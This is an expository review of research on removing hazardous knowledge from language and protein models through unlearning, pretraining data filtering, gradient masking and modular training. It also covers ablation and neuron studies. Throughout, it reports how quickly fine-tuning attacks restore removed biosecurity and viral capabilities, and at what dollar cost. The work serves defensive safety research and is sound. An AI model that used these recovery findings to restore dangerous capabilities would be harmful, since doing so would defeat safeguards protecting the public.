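More recent work often claims slower recovery, which is easier to check than permanent removal. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) compared four unlearning methods on three small models from different developers. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on 100 biosecurity questions from WMDP and measured its accuracy at intervals.

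Under gradient ascent, Qwen3-8B's accuracy had fallen from 64.8% to 38.9%. After 25 steps of fine-tuning it was back to 61.0%, so the recovery fraction was

(61.0 − 38.9) / (64.8 − 38.9) = 22.1 / 25.9 = 85%

Das and Roy's own method, LOCUS, tries to edit only the parts of the network that the dangerous knowledge depends on. It works in three stages:

1. Pair each hazardous question with a similar harmless one, swap internal signals between the two, and see which components change the answer.
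2. Find the directions in which the representations of the two questions differ, leave out whatever general tasks also use, and weaken the rest.
3. Raise the error on the hazardous material by changing about 1% of the weights in the selected components, while avoiding changes that would affect the retain domain.

The table gives accuracy on biosecurity questions for Qwen3-8B, with the recovery fraction in brackets.

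| Method | After unlearning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 61.0% (85%) | 64.5% (99%) |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 58.2% (73%) | 64.1% (97%) |
| Representation-based method | 42.3% | 55.6% (59%) | 63.8% (96%) |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% (25%) | 58.4% (76%) |

LOCUS clearly slowed recovery, and the results for Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini were similar, with recovery fractions of about 74% after 100 steps. But accuracy was still rising when the test ended. Qwen3-8B gained 7.2 points in the last 50 steps, more than the 6.7 points it gained in the first 25. Das and Roy claim that LOCUS makes recovery harder, not that deletion is irreversible, and their figures support that. The practical benefit is modest. LOCUS after 100 steps was still below gradient ascent after 25, so an attacker would need more than four times as many steps, but 100 steps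 is very little training for a model of this size.

The test also lacks a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, and it doesn't separate the facts as Deeb and Roger did, so some of the gain may be new learning from the 100 questions. LOCUS might also have made the model slower to learn anything, which would exaggerate its advantage.

LOCUS damaged general performance much less than gradient ascent did. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 64.9% under LOCUS and to 56.8% under gradient ascent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.42 to 8.91 under LOCUS and to 14.85 under gradient ascent. These individual scores are more reliable than the paper's summary figure, which is that the model kept 87.4% of its general performance after gradient ascent. That figure is supposed to be an average over five tests, but the model kept less than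 87.4% on every one of them.

LOCUS was also selective. When it targeted biosecurity, the biosecurity score fell by 27 points, while the cybersecurity and chemical security scores each fell by less than one point. At least by this measure, the three kinds of dangerous knowledge were largely separable.

After LOCUS, linear probes like those Li and colleagues had relied on recovered the right answer only about 31.5% of the time in the edited layers, compared with more than 76% in the late layers of the original model. Das and Roy treat this as evidence that the method had erased the concept. Yet 100 steps of fine-tuning restored most of the lost capability, so a probe result near chance is not enough to show that the concept was erased.

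### Changing what relearning does not easily restore

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes an explanation for why knowledge returns so fast, and an unlearning method based on it. The explanation uses principal components, the directions along which a set of representations varies. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and reflect patterns shared by many texts, while many minor components reflect details specific to a few texts.

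The researchers tracked Llama-3.1-8B's representations through unlearning and relearning. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. They derive an approximate formula for this:

share reversed along component k ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only about 2% along the minor one. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear, so it is a guide to the pattern and not a guarantee.

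Unlearning should therefore avoid the dominant components. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) does this by subtracting them from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss. The researchers combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains the parts of the network thought to store facts to give outputs unrelated to their original ones. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes dominant directions from each weight update.

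They tested this with Deeb and Roger's design, so relearning could not simply have taught the model the tested facts. The table shows the results on biosecurity questions, where the original model scored 64.0%, and on MMLU, where it scored 65.1%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 85% | 58.7% |
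| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 81% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% | 64.5% |

The last row is one of the strongest unlearning results so far. After relearning, the model did barely better than guessing, and it had lost less than one point on MMLU. But most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU by itself did little. MCU contributed more on cybersecurity, where adding it to CIR reduced the recovery fraction from 45% to 18%. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR also narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after relearning on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

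The method's results depend on its settings. When the researchers removed only two dominant directions in the biosecurity test, accuracy after relearning was 36.7%. With 4 to 32 directions removed, it was between 24.2% and 26.4%. In another variant, they did not remove the direction of the average representation, and accuracy rose from 16.6% to 35.4% during relearning, which was worse than CIR without MCU. A developer who judged these variants only by their scores right after unlearning would have preferred the one that recovered most.

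MCU concentrates its changes in components that carry details of particular examples, and Deeb and Roger warn that their test may miss knowledge hidden fact by fact. The low recovery could therefore mean either that the facts are gone or that retraining on other facts is the wrong way to bring them back. The researchers also leave jailbreaks and quantization for later work. Quantization seems especially worth testing, because rounding can erase small changes to weights.

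### Copying the unlearned model into fresh weights

All the methods so far leave the old weights largely in place. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Korean and arithmetic, the old weights kept some of the unwanted capacity, but a fresh network trained to imitate the same outputs did not acquire it.

Their paper turns this into a method of removal. Developers first apply a standard unlearning method, even if it only suppresses the capacity. They then train a new network to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new network learns the abilities that appear in those outputs, but not those that remain suppressed in the old model. The method works only as well as the suppression, since the new network can also learn any part of the capacity that still appears in the outputs.

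Training from entirely random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a version called UNDO, which starts from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model. More scrambling destroys more of the leftover capacity, but the copy then needs more training to regain its useful abilities. Developers can choose how much to scramble the copy based on how much robustness they want and how much training they can do.

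In the language and arithmetic experiments, models treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. By comparison with a model that never had the capacity, UNDO removed the capacity rather than suppressing it. The evidence comes from small models and harmless capacities, although UNDO also made unlearning on WMDP harder to reverse.

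UNDO matched the model trained from scratch with 60–80% of the computing that training from scratch would have needed. At that proportion, removing one capacity from a model that took ten weeks to train would take another six to eight weeks on the same hardware. However, developers need to identify the unwanted material in only about 0.01% of the training data, which could make UNDO cheaper than starting again when a model already exists. Filtering the data beforehand is the more durable alternative for a model that developers have yet to train.

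## Training experiments in which the model never learns the dangerous material

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that pre-training has already spread through a network. Developers who haven't trained a model yet can instead choose what it learns. They can remove dangerous documents, or only the dangerous words, from the training data. They can also steer what the model learns from dangerous text into a few parameters and delete those afterwards.

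Researchers who train a model from scratch on filtered data can also train a second one of the same size, in the same way, on the unfiltered data. Comparing the two shows how much the filter reduced performance on dangerous questions and on harmless tasks. Without the second model, researchers could not tell whether a low score on dangerous questions came from the filter or from the model being too small to answer them. The second model also sets the target for a relearning test, because the capacity has fully returned once the filtered model performs as well as the unfiltered one. If the filter caught everything, reaching that target means teaching the material from scratch, which can still take little compute.

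### Filtering whole documents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested document filtering on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a small language model to score every document for harmful content and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each set.

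On WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless abilities. But the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, so the filter had little to prevent. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the filtered model to see whether the knowledge came back.

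Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it filters. Of the methods they tried, prompting a large model with a description of harmful content worked best for labelling artificial test documents. But when they added this method as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

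O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a much more demanding test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers, which came to 8.4% of pre-training documents. A weaker version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

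A model can get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the models judged each answer separately and couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they showed no loss on tests unrelated to biology.

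The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after training. The test ended there, though, so it did not measure how many steps full recovery would take. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power.

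Harmless fine-tuning gave a clearer sign that the filtered models lacked hazardous knowledge. Circuit breaking, one of the rival defences, trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which showed that knowledge had remained in the model, but it did not improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

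O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false biology documents into the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. This slightly slowed relearning, but it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Filtering training data may work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest the difference arises because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic without precise knowledge. If so, filtering would do little to prevent an ability like deception,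 which a model could pick up from novels and news reports.

### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when only one paragraph is dangerous. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from occasional quoted sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tests a filter that removes individual tokens. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the closest subject that the model should still learn.

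The experiments compared two methods, loss masking and token removal. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "She took ibuprofen for the fever and then watched a film." Under loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its errors in predicting the medical words. Under token removal, a placeholder also replaces those words, so the model never sees them. Token removal hides more but leaves gaps in the text the model learns from.

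For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. An unfiltered model could match the error of the largest document-filtered model (1.8 billion parameters) on medical text with about one thirtieth of the training computation. It needed only about one seven-thousandth to match the model of the same size trained with token removal. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They were slightly weaker in biology and no worse in other subjects.

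These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Developers can compensate by removing every token that looks remotely medical, but the model then loses more of its other abilities.

Filtering also affected how well the models learned to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often.

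To test relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models, including one treated with RMU, on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations of the forget domain. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. The advantage of document filtering over unlearning was thus much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different filters and subjects and compared filtering with different defences, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

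### Steering dangerous knowledge into parameters that developers delete

Any filter will miss some dangerous text, and a filtered model learns from whatever gets through. *Gradient Routing* (2024) instead trains the model on dangerous text but lets developers control which weights learn from it. A gradient is the set of numbers that determines how training changes each weight. Developers specify which weights the gradient from each piece of training data may change. The finished network runs normally and doesn't have to sort its inputs.

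This method falls between prevention and removal. The full network does learn the dangerous material, but the developers decide in advance where in the network to put it, so they don't have to search for it later.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developers reserve a small group of weights in each layer for the forget domain.
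2. When the model reads text labelled dangerous, it makes its predictions with all its weights, and training calculates a change for each of them. Training then cancels the changes to the unreserved weights, so that only the reserved ones learn.
3. When the model reads text labelled harmless, training temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero. The other weights learn to work without them.
4. When the model reads unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.
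5. After training, the developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose an unreserved weight is 0.50 and a reserved weight is 0.20, and training on a dangerous sentence would raise them by 0.03 and 0.04. Masking cancels the first change, so the weights become 0.50 and 0.24. When the developers later set the reserved weight to zero, nothing from that sentence remains in either weight.

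Mislabelled text is less of a problem for this method than for a filter. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the dangerous subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. With perfect labels, ordinary filtering did better.

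The researchers then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better than the strictly filtered one at the neighbouring subjects. Training with masking took 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

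| Method | Fine-tuning steps to match the unfiltered model in biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

In this test, the knowledge that masking had put in the reserved weights was as hard to restore as knowledge that a strict filter had kept out of the training data.

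Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each dangerous subject its own small module that works alongside a shared core. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can remove any combination of these modules. One training run produced the equivalent of five separately filtered models with a fifth of the compute.

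Text on one of these subjects always trained that subject's module and also trained the core about half the time. Even so, removing a module left the model about as poor at that subject as a model trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues got similar results by training the core on filtered data and then adding a small set of weights for each subject, although these sets worked less well when combined.

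The modules had a clear advantage when half the training data had no labels. The filtered model then performed as well on the unwanted subjects as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. The modular model performed only as well as the unfiltered model had after 60%.

Whether a modular model has lost a capacity depends on who holds the modules. If a company just switches a module off for some customers, the capacity is only confined, and it returns in full when someone switches the module back on. Developers of an open-weight model would have to delete the module before release. Roland and colleagues also say that functional entanglement limits their method, as it does any other.

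### A protein model that never saw viruses

A protein language model processes chains of amino acids much as an ordinary language model processes text, and it learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists use it to estimate how mutations will affect a protein. Because such a model could also help someone design a dangerous virus, the makers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses out of the training data. It was unclear how well this filtering would withstand fine-tuning, partly because there was no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare with the filtered one.

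A team led from the UK AI Security Institute has now run the experiment with matched models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Besides the unfiltered data, they used four filtered sets, each of which excluded everything the narrower ones did:

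- The narrowest filter excluded virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the training proteins).
- The next excluded all families that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells (0.26%).
- The third excluded all viruses (0.88%).
- The widest also excluded non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8%).

They trained the largest models only on the unfiltered data and with the two widest filters.

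The study measures prediction error in nats. If a model gives the correct amino acid a probability p, its error is −ln p. Adding x nats to the average error therefore multiplies the typical probability of the correct amino acid by e⁻ˣ. An extra 0.008 nats lowers that probability by less than 1%, while an extra 0.173 nats lowers it by about 16%.

The researchers also used the models to rank mutations by their effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements (assays). A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how excluding all viruses changed performance on viral proteins.

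| Model size (parameters) | Extra prediction error (nats) | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The changes in rank correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, the error stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size. In a third test, the models had to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it by 0.6 points on non-viral ones. So viral and non-viral proteins were largely separable, at least for these tasks.

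The extra error varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about 78% of it in the largest model. At 650 million parameters, the extra error was 0.361 nats for human-infecting viruses that are not on government control lists, 0.070 nats for most of the listed pathogens, and 0.008 nats for influenza A. The filter therefore had much less effect on many of the viruses that concern governments most, probably because the unfiltered models weren't very good at predicting them.

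### What it cost to put the viruses back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. At every size, the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts, both in average prediction error on viral proteins and in average rank correlation on a second set of viral assays. They still scored lower on some individual assays, by up to 0.136 in rank correlation.

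Recovery was most expensive for prediction error in the 3-billion-parameter model. It took 12–20 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, which the researchers price at $47–79. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. Recovery used fewer than 1.4 billion tokens, under half a percent of the 315 billion in pre-training. A model that can already handle proteins in general apparently needs little extra training to handle viral ones.

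Recovery slightly harmed performance on non-viral proteins. In the 650-million-parameter models, the error on these proteins had risen by 0.011–0.026 nats by the time the viral gap closed. This increase was larger than the change caused by the filter, but small compared with the viral gap of 0.36–0.44 nats in the same models.

The largest model with the widest filter regained some of its lost ability after fine-tuning only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its rank correlation on viral assays rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

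Each model comes from a single training run, so small differences between model sizes are uncertain. The models also trained for less than a third as long as the standard versions of the same design. Since the gap on viral proteins was still growing when training stopped, a fully trained model would probably lose more from filtering, and the lost ability might be harder to restore.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

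Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering leaves a wider gap in larger models. Roland and colleagues covered the widest range of language model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns, which they can get from any text, while larger models also learn the details of each subject, which a filter can withhold.

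A larger filtered model can be more capable than a smaller one even if it falls further behind its unfiltered counterpart. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, rank correlation on viral assays rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered protein model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viruses. The largest filtered model was better at this task than the smallest unfiltered one. To judge whether a filtered model is safe to release, developers need to look at what it can do as well as how far it falls behind the unfiltered version.

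The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford say much larger models might learn a dangerous capacity from the few examples a filter misses.

The studies appear to disagree about how the cost of recovery changes with size.

| Study | Pre-training data as models grow | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Increases | Recovery takes fewer tokens as a share of pre-training |
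| Maiwald and colleagues | Stays at 315 billion tokens | Recovery takes more tokens, both in total and as a share |
| Roland and colleagues | Increases | The same small sample restores less |

Maiwald and colleagues describe their result as contrary to Rathi and Radford's, but much of the conflict may come from measuring recovery as a share of pre-training. Suppose a model ten times as large gets ten times as much pre-training data and needs five times as many tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford would report that the share had halved. But each token takes about ten times as much computing in the larger model, so recovery takes about fifty times as much computing in total. When the amount of pre-training data stays the same, the share can fall only if the number of recovery tokens falls.

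There may still be a real difference between proteins and text. Larger protein models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they had so much more to learn that they needed more tokens overall. In another kind of model, the faster learning might more than make up for this, so that larger models would need fewer tokens.

Roland and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about how much data a model needs to recover, because they gave every model the same sample of about 500,000 tokens and did not continue training until the models recovered. Larger models had seen far more data in pre-training, so the sample added proportionally less. The largest protein model needed more than a thousand times as many tokens to recover.

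Restoring these models costs little in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Restoring their own 3-billion-parameter model took roughly three to six times as much computing as restoring one with 650 million. If cost kept rising in proportion to model size, a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000–8,000 to restore. That price would not deter a determined group, though it might deter a curious individual.

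These prices apply only if the person already has the right data. That is realistic for viral proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Text about weapons may be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues think a good collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help, though they say nobody has established how good it would have to be.

When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some virus families from the training data, the models did worse on those families and about as well as before on most of the others. Data on one family was apparently a poor substitute for data on another, so someone who wanted to restore performance on a particular family would probably need sequences from that family. Restricting access to those sequences may therefore protect more than the filter does.

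## Measurements of what capacities share inside a network

Developers who filter or mask training data can influence which parts of a network serve a dangerous subject. With a finished model, they first have to find out which parts the dangerous capacity uses and whether the wanted task also depends on them. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means switching off one part of a network and measuring what changes. The knockouts used to map functions in Avida work the same way.

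### How ablation works

Most layers of a language model have two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The other, called an MLP, has thousands of units called neurons. Both parts add their outputs to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next token.

Researchers can ablate a layer, a neuron or a direction (a particular combination of many neurons or weights) by setting its output to zero or replacing it with the output from an unrelated prompt. They then test the model on every function they care about. If ablating one part makes the model worse at both dangerous questions and ordinary chemistry, the two capacities probably share that part.

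### Separating memorised text from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from the language model OLMo-2 7B without harming its reasoning. They chose what to remove based on curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

Suppose a small change in one direction raises the error by 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while a change in another raises it by 50 on a single memorised passage and doesn't affect the rest. The average increase is 1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to affect only a few texts.

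The researchers wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ is a direction in the signals entering the matrix, uᵢ is a direction in the signals leaving it, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the component that links them. They estimated each component's curvature as λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ reflects how strongly typical text activates vⱼ and λᵢ reflects how sensitive the error is to changes along uᵢ. In three late layers, they kept components in descending order of curvature until these made up at least 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if four components had curvatures of 50, 30, 15 and 5, they would keep the first two.

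| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, but the edit itself did not need a list of passages to forget. It lowered exact recitation of a set of historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which trains on examples of what to forget, left recitation at 60% because these quotations were not among its examples.

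The damage to arithmetic was narrow. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and got the right three numbers, 20, 80 and 160, but gave their sum as 220. Its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science part of the same test stayed at about 26%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

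Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city. Dangerous technical knowledge may also consist largely of rare facts, so an edit like this would probably reduce it, along with knowledge of harmless rare facts and the ability to do arithmetic.

These results don't prove that arithmetic and memorised text share parts, because the edit removed a very large number of components at once and the two abilities could depend on different ones. If so, a more selective edit might separate them. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or it may use specialised directions for precise calculation.

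They do not claim to have fully removed the memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring it back. Changing the position of the prompt already brought some of it back, raising the average length of the exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### When other layers compensate

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 factual statements. Ablating a layer often lowered the score of the model's preferred answer by much less than the layer had directly contributed to it.

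Two changes in later layers partly made up for the loss. An attention layer contributed more than before, which the researchers named the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads. Some MLP layers that normally lowered the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, so ablating a layer there that normally adds 10 points would lower the final score by about 3.

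This happened immediately, without further training. It also happened in a model whose parts had never been randomly switched off during training, so practice at coping with missing parts cannot explain it.

That experiment is more than three years old, and in light of later work, "repair" may be too strong a word for some of the effect. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales the running total to a standard size. When one contribution disappears, rescaling can enlarge the others even though none has taken over its function.

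Self-repair also depends on where the damage is. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often fell right after an ablated layer and recovered in later layers, but TabPFN 2.5 typically did not recover from damage to early layers.

Some components do act as backups, however. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by removing the main components for a task, then measuring how much more damage removing each other component does than it would in the intact model. If removing a component lowers performance by 1 point in the intact model but by 30 points once the main components are gone, it is probably a backup. The method found the known backups in a much-studied circuit, first described in the GPT-2 family, that identifies which person a sentence refers to. The paper also applies the method to eight models outside that family.

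A mathematical proof shows that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The bacteria that lost FleQ posed the same problem, because their slower route to swimming became visible only after researchers also deleted the faster one. A developer who ablates the main route to a dangerous capacity therefore has to search for backups again in the damaged model.

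### Concepts that returned in other neurons

Retraining allows a more lasting recovery. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They then set to zero the weights of the half of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the score for recognising names (1 is perfect) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915, a recovery fraction of 98%.

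The concept had moved from later layers, where it had been strongest, to earlier ones, often into neurons that had already responded to something similar. Those neurons now represented a mixture of their old concepts and the relocated one, so a second attempt to remove it might do more damage to other functions than the first.

This is weak evidence that the concept had survived the pruning. The model had originally learned the task in three passes through the same data, so two passes may have been enough to teach it again. The ranking was also poor at identifying the neurons most important for the task in another model, DistilGPT2. Removing the top-ranked neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Deeb and Roger's later tests on held-out facts are stronger evidence.

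### Neurons with one main job

Several studies from late 2026 challenge researchers' long-held view that most neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts. If that view is correct, removing a neuron that helps with a dangerous task would also tend to damage unrelated functions.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the count includes.

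In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once to the network's running total in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A neuron with one clear function can still serve several capacities. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who removed this neuron to erase the model's knowledge of the tool might also make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible.

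Avida programs show the same property more clearly. Every instruction has one exact, known job, yet the AND and EQU tasks still shared instructions. Functional entanglement depends on which tasks use a part, so it can remain even when researchers understand every part perfectly.

The number of neurons involved is another obstacle. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. Because people can interpret what these neurons do, developers could find it easier to predict which other facts the model would get wrong if the neurons were disabled.

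Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a selection of its MLP modules. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected modules, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. The active neurons change from token to token, so this does not mean that developers could permanently delete 92.2% of the neurons.

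*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to this work, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold because larger models have so many more neurons. If dangerous capacities follow the same pattern, larger models will use more parts for them, and developers will have more possible overlaps to check.

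Larger models may also divide their concepts more finely. In image models, Cammarata found that a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. A similar division between dangerous and harmless chemistry would make it easier to remove the first without damaging the second, but nobody has shown that capacities divide this way.

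### Stitching the original model to the unlearned one

Activation stitching supplies one model with internal signals from another, whereas ablation removes part of a network. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) used stitching on versions of Zephyr-7B that three unlearning methods had made worse at WMDP's biology questions: ELM, SimNPO and RMU, which scrambles the model's representations of dangerous text. They gave the same question to the original model (the donor) and the unlearned model (the receiver). At a chosen layer, they replaced the receiver's signals with the donor's and let the receiver's remaining layers produce the answer.

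The original model answered 65.0% of the questions correctly. The last column of the table comes from a control in which the donor received the answer options in a different order.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy without stitching | Accuracy with stitching | Choices that were correct for the donor's reordered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.6% | 63.2% | 60.6% |
| ELM | 24.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
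| SimNPO | 46.0% | 65.4% | 64.0% |

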